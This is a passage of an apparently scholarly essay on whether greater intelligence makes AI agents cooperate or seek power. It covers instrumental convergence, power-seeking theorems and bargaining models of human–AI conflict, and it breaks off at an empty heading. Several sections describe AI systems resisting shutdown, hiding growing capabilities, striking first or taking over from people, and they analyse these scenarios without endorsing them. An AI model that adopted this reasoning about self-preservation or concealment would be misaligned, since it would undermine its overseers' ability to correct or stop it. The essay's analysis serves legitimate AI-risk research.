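In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues that as human brains became more powerful, evolution also gave us enough safeguards, including a desire for children, to keep us reproducing. Measured by copies of their genes, humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. We also know of no ruins left by intelligent species that died out because they stopped reproducing, which we might expect to find if greater intelligence usually had that effect.

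One commenter objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes with the most copies in total, and that people with every opportunity to spread their genes often choose to have few children. Cannell replied that the details don't matter, because humans aren't a failure by any reasonable measure. He's right that we haven't died out, but developers want more from AI than the equivalent of a large population. Another commenter proposed measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and noted that only cattle do better than humans by that measure, because we breed them for food.

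The absence of ruins is also weak evidence, because no other species seems to have reached our level of technology. We therefore have only one case, and its success would be unsurprising even if half of all such species died out. As Cannell acknowledges, only a species that survived could consider the question.

Evolution also continually corrects failures, an advantage that AI developers could lose. If some people stop wanting children, the descendants of those who still want them gradually take their place. Developers can make similar corrections only while they can retrain or replace their systems.

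### Learning from human writing

Machines could acquire human dispositions without evolving them, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing. Agüera y Arcas describes the models as condensed versions of our collective intelligence. A system that learns to continue any human text also learns how people keep promises, apologise and object to cruelty.

This is probably a better reason for optimism than anything in prehistory, but it's a different argument, because if a language model is cooperative from copying cooperative people, its intelligence isn't what made it cooperative. The argument also makes the dispute over early violence almost irrelevant. Most of the text used to train the models dates from the last few centuries, and none of it is by people who lived before farming. Even if the true rate of prehistoric killing were twice Thomson and Halstead's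 estimate, the models would still have learned about human behaviour almost entirely from the same books and websites.

People also write threats, frauds and war propaganda. Agüera y Arcas accepts that AI can reproduce jealous and controlling behaviour, and cites the chatbot persona Sydney as an example. Much human writing praises loyalty to one's own side against outsiders, so a model could learn parochial altruism as easily as sympathy for everyone. It isn't clear whom the model would treat as its own side. Developers try to strengthen the patterns they want and weaken the others. To the extent that they succeed, the model cooperates because they trained it to, not by default.

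Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares give a deeper reason for doubt in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that our ancestors needed to predict friends and rivals, and that the easiest way was to use their own brains as models of other people's. These models weren't fully separate from their own feelings, which is why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI doesn't start with a human brain or body, so it has to learn about pain as a fact about something unlike itself. They compare this with a robot arm, which works without the blood that a human arm needs.

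They think culture added further accidents. For example, they think the belief that God made all people played an important part in ending most slavery, and they aren't sure humanity would have ended it without that belief. So developers can't just raise an AI like a child, because the same upbringing would affect a different kind of mind differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their account of empathy is a simplified guess. It still identifies a gap in the argument from human writing, since predicting what a grieving person will write is not the same as caring about them. This makes fluent writing about feelings poor evidence of concern for people, but it doesn't rule out that training on human writing could produce such concern.

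If Anyone Builds It says its authors would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think kindness is even less likely to appear on its own in an AI. The figure for aliens has the same weakness as the optimists' claims, because both rest on a single species.

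## The argument from instrumental convergence

The best-known argument for expecting AI to seek power is based on what would help an agent achieve its goal, and doesn't rely on evidence from any species. The argument's premises, and what people use it to predict, determine whether prehistoric violence matters to it.

### Goals and the means to them

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, he says that a robot whose only goal is to play chess would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot could not play if it were turned off, so it would have a reason to stop people from turning it off. It would also have reasons to improve its software, copy itself onto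 other machines and take resources.

Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is and however engineers built the system. He calls the resulting tendencies "drives". *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) compares them to animal drives only in that a system will act on them unless something contradicts them. A robot would work out that it needs to stay on, although the word "drive" suggests something inborn, like an animal's hunger.

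In his talk, Omohundro mentions evolution only as one of the things that make agents more rational. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and money travelling in circles. Competitors exploit such inconsistencies, both in nature and in markets, so agents that have them tend to lose out. An AI that could examine and rewrite itself might remove its inconsistencies before anyone exploited them, without having to evolve over generations.

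Bostrom (2012) divided the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. His list includes survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

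Convergence might be harmless if intelligence reliably produced good goals, as Hall and Watson expect, because a kind agent would use its power kindly. The orthogonality thesis denies that intelligence reliably produces such goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) of an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. This AI would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove possible threats, which could include people. People are also made of matter that the AI could use.

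The argument needs four premises:

- The agent has a final goal that depends on what happens in the world.
- It can predict the results of its actions, and it chooses actions that serve the goal.
- Survival, resources and other kinds of power would help with most such goals.
- Nothing else the agent cares about outweighs the benefit of acquiring them.

None of these mentions ancestors, childhood or human nature, and they don't imply catastrophe by themselves. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the case for catastrophe also requires that developers can't be confident they have trained the tendency out, and that a superhuman agent seeking power would endanger people.

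### One final state or three

Critics such as Zador and LeCun had suggested that people who fear power-seeking machines are projecting human traits onto them. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of this dispute with mathematics. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model with no human traits in it. The model consists of a set of states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

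Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A leads to a final state in which the agent is permanently switched off. Option B leads to a junction, where the agent can choose any of three other final states. The agent stays in its final state forever, so over the long run only the reward there matters. If we draw the rewards of the four final states independently from the same continuous distribution, each has a 1 in 4 chance of being the highest. Option B is therefore the better choice three times in four. If it led to 99 final states instead of three, it would be the better choice 99 times in 100.

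The result doesn't require random rewards. Take any four different numbers, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four final states, and in 18 of them the 10 belongs to a state that only option B can reach. Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting the rearrangements of a set of rewards in this way. They prove that if one option's futures include a copy of another's, at least as many rearrangements favour the first option as the second. Many models represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it.

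The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. If we keep the rules but change how the game awards points, avoiding the ghosts is still best under most scoring systems, since a dead player can't reach any other state.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and an optimal policy. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over the long run. Without some concern for the future, an agent has no reason to keep its options open. If the agent in the example cared only about the next state, it would compare the reward for being off with the reward at the junction and, with rewards drawn as before, choose each option half the time.

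Even under these assumptions, gaining power isn't always best. Turner and colleagues measure power as the average reward an agent could obtain across many goals. They describe a small environment in which the move that gains more power by this measure is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn goals.

Turner and colleagues write that their results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent AI will seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents would take resources from others, and they acknowledge that developers try to choose good rewards, not arbitrary ones. Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar reached a similar conclusion about shutdown for agents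 that learn a goal compatible with their training. But it adds that Turner has warned against assuming that a trained system tries to maximise reward. A system rewarded for helpful answers might have learned to pursue some other goal, or hardly any goal at all.

### Counting sheep

The figure of three in four depends on how we divide up the possible futures. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and from which it can never leave. If option A led to six such states instead of one, the highest reward would be in Dreamland six times in nine, so option A would usually be the best choice.

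Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive answers. They can accept that agents would go to Dreamland, which would give engineers an easy way to make them harmless. Or they can say that a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike. But then we can't predict much from a model having one shutdown state and many others, because the number of states depends on how someone drew the model.

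This is a strong objection to treating "three in four" as the probability that a real AI will resist shutdown. It is weaker against Omohundro's original argument, which doesn't count states. The chess robot has reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland because it can't play chess in either.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a trained agent from the rearranged rewards. There are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the street than to help her, but that doesn't make a well-brought-up person likely to harm her. Similarly, if training reliably gives an AI decent values, it doesn't matter how many terrible values it might have had instead. The theorem doesn't show whether training is that reliable, because the model doesn't include training.

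### Having power and pursuing it

Gallow mainly objects that Bostrom infers too quickly that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, yet few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. If an AI's only goal is to bring you milk from the shop as soon as possible, building a better brain or taking over the shop first would only delay the delivery.

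Gallow then grants Bostrom the assumption that we should treat a superintelligent agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires. Even so, in a single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. This holds even when the choice is between seizing resources and leaving them alone, because the agent might care about what it does as well as what it ends up with. For example, an AI that loves calculating pi might not want to stop to seize resources.

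Gallow does find three biases. An agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to preserve its current desires, and to choose options that allow more choices later. The last bias agrees with the example of the four final states, but Gallow shows that it isn't a bias toward survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing could lead to many more choices, so the agent is more likely to play, despite the 1 in 6 chance of dying.

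Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false", and that people should study what AI systems actually want instead of theorizing about it. Both points are reasonable if we know nothing about an agent's desires. But developers want agents that make money, write software or do research, not agents with random desires, and more computing power helps with many of these tasks. Knowing what the agents are for could therefore make power-seeking seem more or less likely than Gallow calculates.

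Tarsney replied to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. In Tarsney's account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of results, including results that are only probable. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if the first makes available everything the second does and more. The agent is practically certain to choose the first if it improves the agent's prospects in every direction, which plentiful money or energy might come close to doing.

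Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, and that it cares only about final outcomes. These assumptions account for much of the disagreement with Gallow, who lets the agent object to the way it gets power.

Tarsney also finds a limit to the argument, because many options don't have a clear order of power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With one option, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. With the other option, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 50 percent and leave the rest at about 17 percent each. The better choice depends on the goal:

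| Option | Chance of success if only one outcome is bad | Chance of success if only one outcome is good |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 100% | 33% |
| Make one outcome more likely | 83% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance at the best. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict both agents' choices.

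This matters less when absolute power is within reach. An agent that could bring about any outcome would be at least as well off as in any other position, whatever its goal. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-total control than about agents in a world like ours, where even the strongest face many rivals and seeking power is risky. By that standard, the thesis would be most useful for predicting the behaviour of a machine far stronger than everyone around it and least useful for predicting that of foragers of equal strength.

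Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, or that one agent's power must come at another's expense. If four friends order a pizza and each would happily accept any topping another suggests, all four have complete power over the pizza. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't give way.

### Whether only evolution can produce a wish to survive

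Boudry, writing for Human Progress, challenges the argument by claiming, like Zador and LeCun, that a survival instinct comes from blind natural selection, not from intelligence. He thinks people who expect machines to protect themselves are treating them as if they were evolved animals. A chess program in some sense "wants" to win, but no program resists when someone unplugs it just before checkmate.

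Boudry is right that intelligence doesn't bring an inborn fear of death, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on one. His robot protects itself only so that it can play more chess. Ordinary chess programs don't refute his argument either, because they search only through moves on a board, and the power cable isn't on the board. A program would have a reason to protect the cable only if its model included the cable, it could affect the cable, and its goal of winning extended beyond the current search for a move.

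Boudry argues more convincingly that developers needn't build systems with goals like that. He suggests goals such as "do this only while you are running, and always subject to further instructions", with no reward for resisting shutdown. Omohundro expects restrictions to fail because an intelligent system would treat them as obstacles and find ways around them. That is a good reply if the restriction conflicts with the system's goals, but shutdown is not an obstacle for a system that is indifferent to whether it keeps running.

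It is hard to give a system that goal and to know that it has it. A deadline isn't enough, since an agent that must fetch coffee by noon still has a reason to stay on until noon. A penalty for resisting shutdown might only teach a system to resist in ways that nobody notices, as Byrnes warns about penalties for lying. Developers also have a reason to build agents with longer plans. Tarsney notes that systems that carry out complex plans on their own are very valuable because they could replace a great deal of human labour.

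Boudry accepts that an intelligent system can have any goal, or even none. He and Bostrom therefore disagree mainly about which goals developers will give their machines, a question that can't be answered with evidence from evolution or prehistory.

### What evidence about early humans could change

People use the term "instrumental convergence" for several claims, and the evidence from prehistory bears on them differently.

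The most modest version of the argument is a conditional claim: if an agent plans effectively for far-reaching goals, it will usually have some reason to gain power. For example, a robot built to play chess can't play if someone has turned it off. Evidence about how violent early humans were doesn't affect this claim. To refute it, one would have to show that power is less useful than it seems or usually not worth what an agent must give up to get it, as Gallow tries to do.

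Bostrom and Omohundro also predict what real AI systems will do. This prediction further assumes that those systems will plan for far-reaching goals and that nothing else they care about will hold them back. Thorstad points out that even an agent that wants power may want only a little of it. He finds money useful and hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

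Humans count as evidence, since they show that intelligent agents can value power and still refuse to take it by force. But they are weak evidence about machines, because social instincts and the fear of punishment restrain people. A more peaceful prehistory might mean that those instincts were stronger than we thought, or that people had less to fight over, but it wouldn't mean that a machine has those instincts.

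Thorstad bases his own case for optimism on machines rather than foragers. He told GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model didn't take the goal literally, as a much cruder program might have. It is weaker evidence of what a far more capable system would do when it could act, but it still bears more directly on the prediction than evidence from human evolution does.

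A third claim is about which means are useful for most goals. Bostrom's list doesn't include allies, trading partners or a reputation for honesty, but these help with many goals too. Omohundro considered this possibility in his talk *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), whose abstract notes that recent work in biology and economics emphasises cooperation as well as competition. Gallow adds that killing everyone might leave an agent with fewer choices, since other agents often create choices.

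Human prehistory is most relevant to this claim. Foragers with different aims often traded and kept the peace without a ruler, so cooperation was evidently a good way to get what they wanted. But if an agent cooperates only as a means to its goals, it has reason to stop as soon as something else works better, which becomes more likely as one side grows much stronger than the other.

An agent might also have reason to change its own goals to cooperate or defend itself. In his talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with an exception to the rule that agents will preserve their goals. An agent could give itself a real desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even to its own detriment, and show others the change. The threat would be more believable because the agent would want to carry it out. Similarly, an agent might make itself care about keeping its promises, provided that others could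 check the change. Human anger and loyalty may do something similar, but they evolved, whereas a machine would acquire such motives only if it or its developers saw the benefit.

### Human conquest as evidence

Pessimists also reason from human history, and Boudry lists several of their comparisons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the threat from superintelligence the "gorilla problem", because gorillas are stronger than people but now depend on our mercy. The historian Yuval Noah Harari writes that AI is likely to be the "alpha predator" of its era. Others compare humanity's future with what happened to the Indigenous peoples of the Americas after Europeans arrived.

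If human kindness is poor evidence that intelligence makes agents kind, human warfare is equally poor evidence that it makes them want to dominate. People who fought wars had evolved desires for status, revenge and mates, which a machine needn't share. The conquest of the Americas was also a conflict within one species. The invaders had deadlier weapons, carried diseases to which the local people had little resistance, and often had local allies, but they weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered.

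Forager violence doesn't look much like instrumental convergence either. Very few of the killings that Fry and Söderberg counted were about borders or resources. The stated reasons may be incomplete, since people who killed their rivals could gain land or safety without mentioning it. But those records give little support to the claim that intelligent agents calmly kill for resources.

Boudry quotes Pinker's joke, in reply to the pessimists, that we already know of a highly intelligent group that didn't turn into ruthless conquerors, namely women. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks intelligence by itself creates a lust for power, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, who never said that it did. Boudry adds in a footnote that women have a survival instinct too, and won't let others rewrite their goals.

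The gorilla comparison is more useful as a point about ability than about motive. Few people wish gorillas any harm, yet people have cleared much of their forest for farms, timber and mines. Gorillas can't stop this, and their survival now depends largely on what humans want. The instrumental convergence argument likewise requires only that a much stronger agent has other uses for the land, not that it feels hatred or has an instinct for war.

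## Cooperation when one side is much stronger

An agent that has other uses for someone's land could buy it, hire the owner or build elsewhere instead of seizing it. Conquest makes sense only if the land is worth more than what the conqueror would lose by fighting for it, and if the conqueror won't miss anything the losers used to provide. Some optimists think these conditions seldom hold, whatever the agent's goal, and that the reasoning behind instrumental convergence should therefore favour cooperation at least as often as conquest.

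### What people could offer a machine

Two parties can trade without sharing goals, and comparative advantage lets both gain even when one is better at everything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work. She saves money by paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

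They then imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers better than people could, but any computing power it used to steer repair robots would be unavailable for finding primes. It might therefore hire people to maintain them and pay with something it could produce easily, such as a vaccine formula.

An AI could gain by employing people only if it is short of something they can live without, such as advanced computer chips. But people need energy to live. If energy is what limits the AI, Salib and Goldstein accept that its best plan would be to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

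Horses show how little protection comparative advantage can give. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915, and about 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a cart, but for most owners its work was no longer worth the cost of feeding it. People are better placed because they own land and other property, and could live on the income even if nobody needed their labour. But their safety would then depend on whether a much stronger agent respected their ownership.

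For now, AI depends on people to generate its electricity, make its chips and repair its data centres. Richards and colleagues base their hopes for mutualism on this dependence, and compare our importance to AI with the importance of oxygen-producing plants to us. But they concede that AI might decide people were superfluous if machines ran everything from the mines to the chip factories. They argued in 2023 that such automation was a long way off, because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software, and that people could intervene at each major step.

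Today's AI systems depend on people, which is a good reason to doubt that they would gain by killing everyone, but this reason is weaker for later systems. An AI with long-term plans would have reason to end its dependence, perhaps by helping people automate the supply chain, which many companies want to do anyway. It would also depend on some people much more than others. The people who run power stations and chip factories need a large economy to support them, but probably not all eight billion of us.

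### Bargaining instead of fighting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon developed the standard argument that even enemies should usually prefer a deal. In his example, two sides are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to start a war that gives it an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

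If the stronger side would win a war with probability *p*, it will accept any share of the prize larger than *p* minus the damage it would suffer from fighting. The weaker side will concede any share smaller than *p* plus the damage it would suffer itself. If *p* is 0.6 and the damage to each side would equal 10 percent of the prize, any split that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70 percent is better for both than war. This holds however different their goals are, provided they can divide the prize and neither enjoys gambling.

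The model shows that a peaceful bargain exists, but not that the weaker side will like it. The most the weaker side can keep is 1 − *p* plus the stronger side's cost:

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Its cost of fighting | Most the weaker side can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

When the stronger side has a 99 percent chance of winning, the weaker side may not even get its 2 percent. Fighting gives it only a 1 percent chance at the prize, so if the damage it would suffer is worth more than 1 percent of the prize, it does better to give up the whole prize than to fight.

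A small share could still be worth a lot. If AI made the world economy 50 times larger, 2 percent of it would equal today's entire economy. The stronger side may also place little value on what the weaker side has. Fearon measures the cost of war relative to the value of the prize, so a cost of 1 unit is 1 percent of a prize worth 100 but 20 percent of a prize worth 5. People might therefore be safer if a superintelligence had little use for their property than if they had better weapons.

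Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to AI systems with roughly human-level power. It leaves out much stronger systems because Goldstein thinks strategic models of conflict don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to people stepping on anthills.

Bargaining can fail even between near equals. In Fearon's example, if both sides feel sure of winning, each will demand at least $80 of the $100. Goldstein thinks people and AI systems are especially likely to disagree about who would win, because they have never fought and nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI test into a chance of victory. Some people may also refuse to believe a machine could beat them. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) conclude that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power.

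A large enough advantage from striking first can also make peace unstable. Suppose one side would win 65 percent of the time if it attacked first but only 40 percent if its enemy did, and each side would lose 10 percent of the prize's value by fighting. To have no reason to attack, that side needs at least 55 percent of the prize and its enemy needs at least 50 percent. Those shares add up to 105 percent, so no division can satisfy both. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, as in the repeated game where a defector could remove its partner.

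### Deals with a side that is growing

Fearon also explains why a side that expects to become weaker may start a war it would rather avoid. Suppose people and an AI are dividing something worth 100 in each of two decades. A war costs each side 20, and the winner takes everything from then on. In the first decade, people have a 70 percent chance of winning, so fighting is worth 120 to them (0.7 × 200 − 20). By the second decade, their chance has fallen to 5 percent, and the AI can demand everything because people would lose more by fighting than by giving in. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to people, even if the AI gives them everything in the first decade, so they do better by fighting in the first decade.

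Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 65 in each decade to a war. People would get 130 instead of an expected 120, and the AI would get 70 instead of an expected 40. But once the second decade comes, the AI has no reason to keep its promise. Even if it gave people the entire 100 in the first decade, they would still do better to attack. This is true even if they don't expect the AI to attack them later, because the peace they would have to accept then is bad enough to make attacking now the better choice.

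Goldstein expects this problem to be severe with AI, whose abilities may improve quickly and in sudden jumps. An AI that foresaw a preventive attack might strike first, or hide how capable it was becoming. One solution is for the side gaining power to give up some of its new strength, and Goldstein proposes limiting increases in AI capabilities. But it may be hard to get an AI to accept such a limit, or a reliable off switch, because either would weaken its position in later bargaining.

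### A superintelligence that taxes people

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what a selfish superintelligence would do if people couldn't resist it. In his model, the AI cares nothing for people but wants zinc, which they own and produce. The worst outcome occurs only if the AI is short-sighted and people can neither credibly punish it nor flee to a rival AI that would take less.

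If people can flee, competition between AIs restrains each of them. If they can't, an AI that rules alone still has a reason to leave them enough to keep working. Suppose taking everything would bring it 100 units of zinc this year but only 10 in each later year, because people would lose the incentive to produce, while taxing them would bring in 40 every year. Taxing is at least as good for the AI if it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it needn't grow old and can keep backups of itself.

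Thompson also considers an AI with only one chance to steal from people. People could produce just enough to live on, which would leave little worth stealing. An AI that wanted more would then have to pay them in advance. The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

The model is a useful answer to the view that power and different goals are enough to guarantee extinction. But Thompson assumes that human output remains valuable because of comparative advantage. If machines could use the same land and mines to produce 50 a year, removing people would bring the AI 100 now and 50 in every later year. However patient the AI is, that is better than collecting 40 a year in tax from them. A patient AI would gain more from replacing people than a short-sighted one, because it would care more about the extra 10 each year.

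Thompson deals only briefly with an AI that doesn't need people. He suggests that people might pay the AI to do them less harm, much as a town might pay a factory to pollute less. But they would need something the AI wanted and couldn't simply take. He also counts slavery among the outcomes that avoid catastrophe, with an owner who gives people food, medical care and education only as far as this increases what they produce.

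### Legal rights that make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein, who teach law and philosophy, want to make cooperation more valuable before the gap in power becomes too large. AI systems are property under current law. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals has reason to replace it with one that shares 80 percent, and the AI has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means attacking.

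They propose that AI systems with broadly human abilities should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI could then earn computing power for its own projects, for instance by developing a cancer treatment. Each trade would leave both sides better off, and a war would end future trade. Courts could also deter an AI from breaking the law by fining it, whereas an AI that already expects people to switch it off has little more to lose.

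Salib and Goldstein think that promising not to switch an AI off would be less effective, because people might break the promise as the AI grew stronger. A contract between the two sides not to destroy each other wouldn't work, since nobody would be left to sue after a serious breach. But ordinary trades are small enough for courts to enforce.

One objection is that rich AIs could buy more computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI able to win a war might still gain more from trade, and they would grant it rights only on the condition that it doesn't use its wealth to become more dangerous. But somebody has to notice when the AI breaks that condition and be strong enough to punish it. Salib and Goldstein also accept that even if trade makes peace better for everyone, each side may still attack if it expects the other to.

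They also concede that an AI would have no reason to trade with people if it could defeat them with almost no losses and needed nothing from them. They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach that point, since people could destroy resources as they lost. The proposal therefore looks most useful while each side can still hurt the other. If AI later becomes much stronger, the law will protect people only if AI systems want it to.

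### Rivals that leave each other alone

Some optimists rely on ecology instead of law. One example of mutualism is in Ethiopia, where gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away. The monkeys in turn seem to help the wolves find rodents. People and jellyfish can harm each other, but it is usually easier for people to avoid jellyfish by swimming somewhere else. Indifference can be harmless too, since most people never think about plankton and most plankton are not harmed as a result.

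On this view, greater ability would make it easier for an AI to kill people, but also easier to trade with them or avoid them, so we would have no reason to expect a larger proportion of relationships to end in disaster. An AI could also talk to us. If people could negotiate with ants, they might hire them to inspect narrow pipes.

Most species that live peacefully alongside each other don't need the same things. People leave jellyfish alone partly because they have little use for the water where jellyfish live. People wanted to farm the forests where gorillas live, and gorillas have done much worse. An AI that used a great deal of land and electricity would compete directly with people, so the peace between most species is little evidence of how it would treat them. A more capable AI might also be able to use more resources, and so have more conflicts with people.

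### Large animals after people arrived

Foragers who fought each other were usually close to equal in strength, so we can learn little from their violence about how people behave when the other side can't threaten them. Human encounters with large animals are closer to that situation.

As people spread around the world, many of the largest animals went extinct. Australia lost nearly 90 percent of its genera of animals weighing more than about 44 kilograms, and North America lost more than 70 percent. Africa, where large animals had long lived alongside humans and their ancestors, lost only about a fifth. In 2014, Christopher Sandom and colleagues compared extinctions across the world and found that human arrival explained the pattern much better than climate did.

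Other researchers give climate a larger role. In 2021, Mathew Stewart and colleagues found that the decline of large animals in North America matched changes in temperature but not in human population size. The last ice age was ending about when people spread through the Americas, so the two causes are hard to separate there. But many of these species had survived earlier warm periods. Ground sloths lived on in the Caribbean islands for thousands of years after dying out on the mainland, and disappeared only around the time people arrived.

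New Zealand is a clearer case, because its climate changed little when Polynesians settled there around AD 1300. The islands had nine species of moa, flightless birds that in the largest species weighed more than 200 kilograms. All nine were extinct within about 150 years, although probably only a few thousand people lived there. Hunters killed the birds and collected their eggs faster than the slow-breeding moa could reproduce.

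Thompson's patient ruler would have left enough moa to breed. But nobody owned the moa, so a hunter who spared one was probably leaving it for somebody else. Several AI systems competing for the same resources might treat people similarly, even if a single system in control would keep people alive.

The comparison is misleading in other ways. Moa couldn't offer to trade, warn each other about what was happening or redesign the hunters. The hunters killed them for meat, which an AI doesn't need. Extinctions are also easier to notice than the survival of the many small animals that people ignored, or of the rats that thrived alongside us. The hunted animals' weakness doesn't explain why so many of them died, since mice were weaker still. It mattered more whether people wanted what an animal had and how quickly it could breed.

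### When foragers met stronger peoples

Encounters between unequal human groups avoid some of these problems, because both sides can talk and make agreements. The Moriori lived by fishing, sealing and gathering on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. Their law forbade killing, and duels stopped at first blood. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived with guns. A Moriori council decided to keep the law and offer to share the islands. The Māori killed about 300 of roughly 1,700 Moriori and enslaved the rest. After years of disease and forced labour, only about 100 were alive in 1862, though the Moriori have descendants today.

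The two peoples had common Polynesian ancestors a few centuries earlier, so a difference in inborn intelligence can't explain what happened. The Moriori were about as peaceful as any foragers on record, but how rarely they killed each other didn't make the stronger side peaceful toward them or indicate how much danger they were in.

Trade and legal rights don't always protect the weaker side either. By the 1820s many Cherokee in the south-eastern United States had productive farms and traded with their neighbours. They had treaties with the federal government, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. But settlers wanted the land, where prospectors had found gold. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and perhaps 4,000 died. In terms of Fearon's model, the Cherokee couldn't keep the land because the stronger side had too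 little to lose by taking it.

Some foragers lived beside farmers for a long time. In the Blätterhöhle, a cave in western Germany, people who lived largely on fish were still burying their dead about 2,000 years after farming reached the region, and farmers used the same cave. The two groups may have got along because they made their living in different places. Farmers preferred fertile soil, and the foragers needed rivers.

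These cases are more relevant to AI than killing rates among equals, but both sides were still human. An AI may not share the conquerors' desires, or the sympathy that led some of their own people to protest on the victims' behalf.

### When the stronger side held back

Perhaps a hundred foragers live on North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, and they attack people who land. India could easily overrun the island, but it forbids outsiders to approach. When the islanders killed an American missionary in 2018, the authorities didn't punish them or force a landing to recover his body. Around 1880, a British officer had kidnapped six islanders, two of whom soon died. The islanders were no better able to defend themselves in 2018 than they had been then, but India had laws to protect them and little use for their island.

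Whales couldn't punish whalers, yet most countries stopped commercial whaling in the 1980s. By then whalers had killed more than 99 percent of Antarctic blue whales, and manufacturers had cheaper substitutes for whale oil. Sympathy probably helped save the remaining whales, but only after whaling had become much less profitable.

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is stronger evidence that people will sometimes give up something valuable for those who can't force them to. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that it cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for about 60 years. Supporters had signed petitions and given up slave-grown sugar, although most would never meet an enslaved person. But Britain had been one of the largest slave traders until 1807. Its people hadn't become much more intelligent since then. Its policy changed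 because enough of them came to care about enslaved people and organised to make the government act.

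## What present AI systems show

If intelligence itself makes agents cooperative, AI systems should become more cooperative as they become more capable. This prediction is easier to test than claims about prehistory, because researchers can give a weak model and a strong one the same choice hundreds of times. Most researchers have used the economic games that psychologists use to study people, with points instead of money.

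### Models that reason before answering

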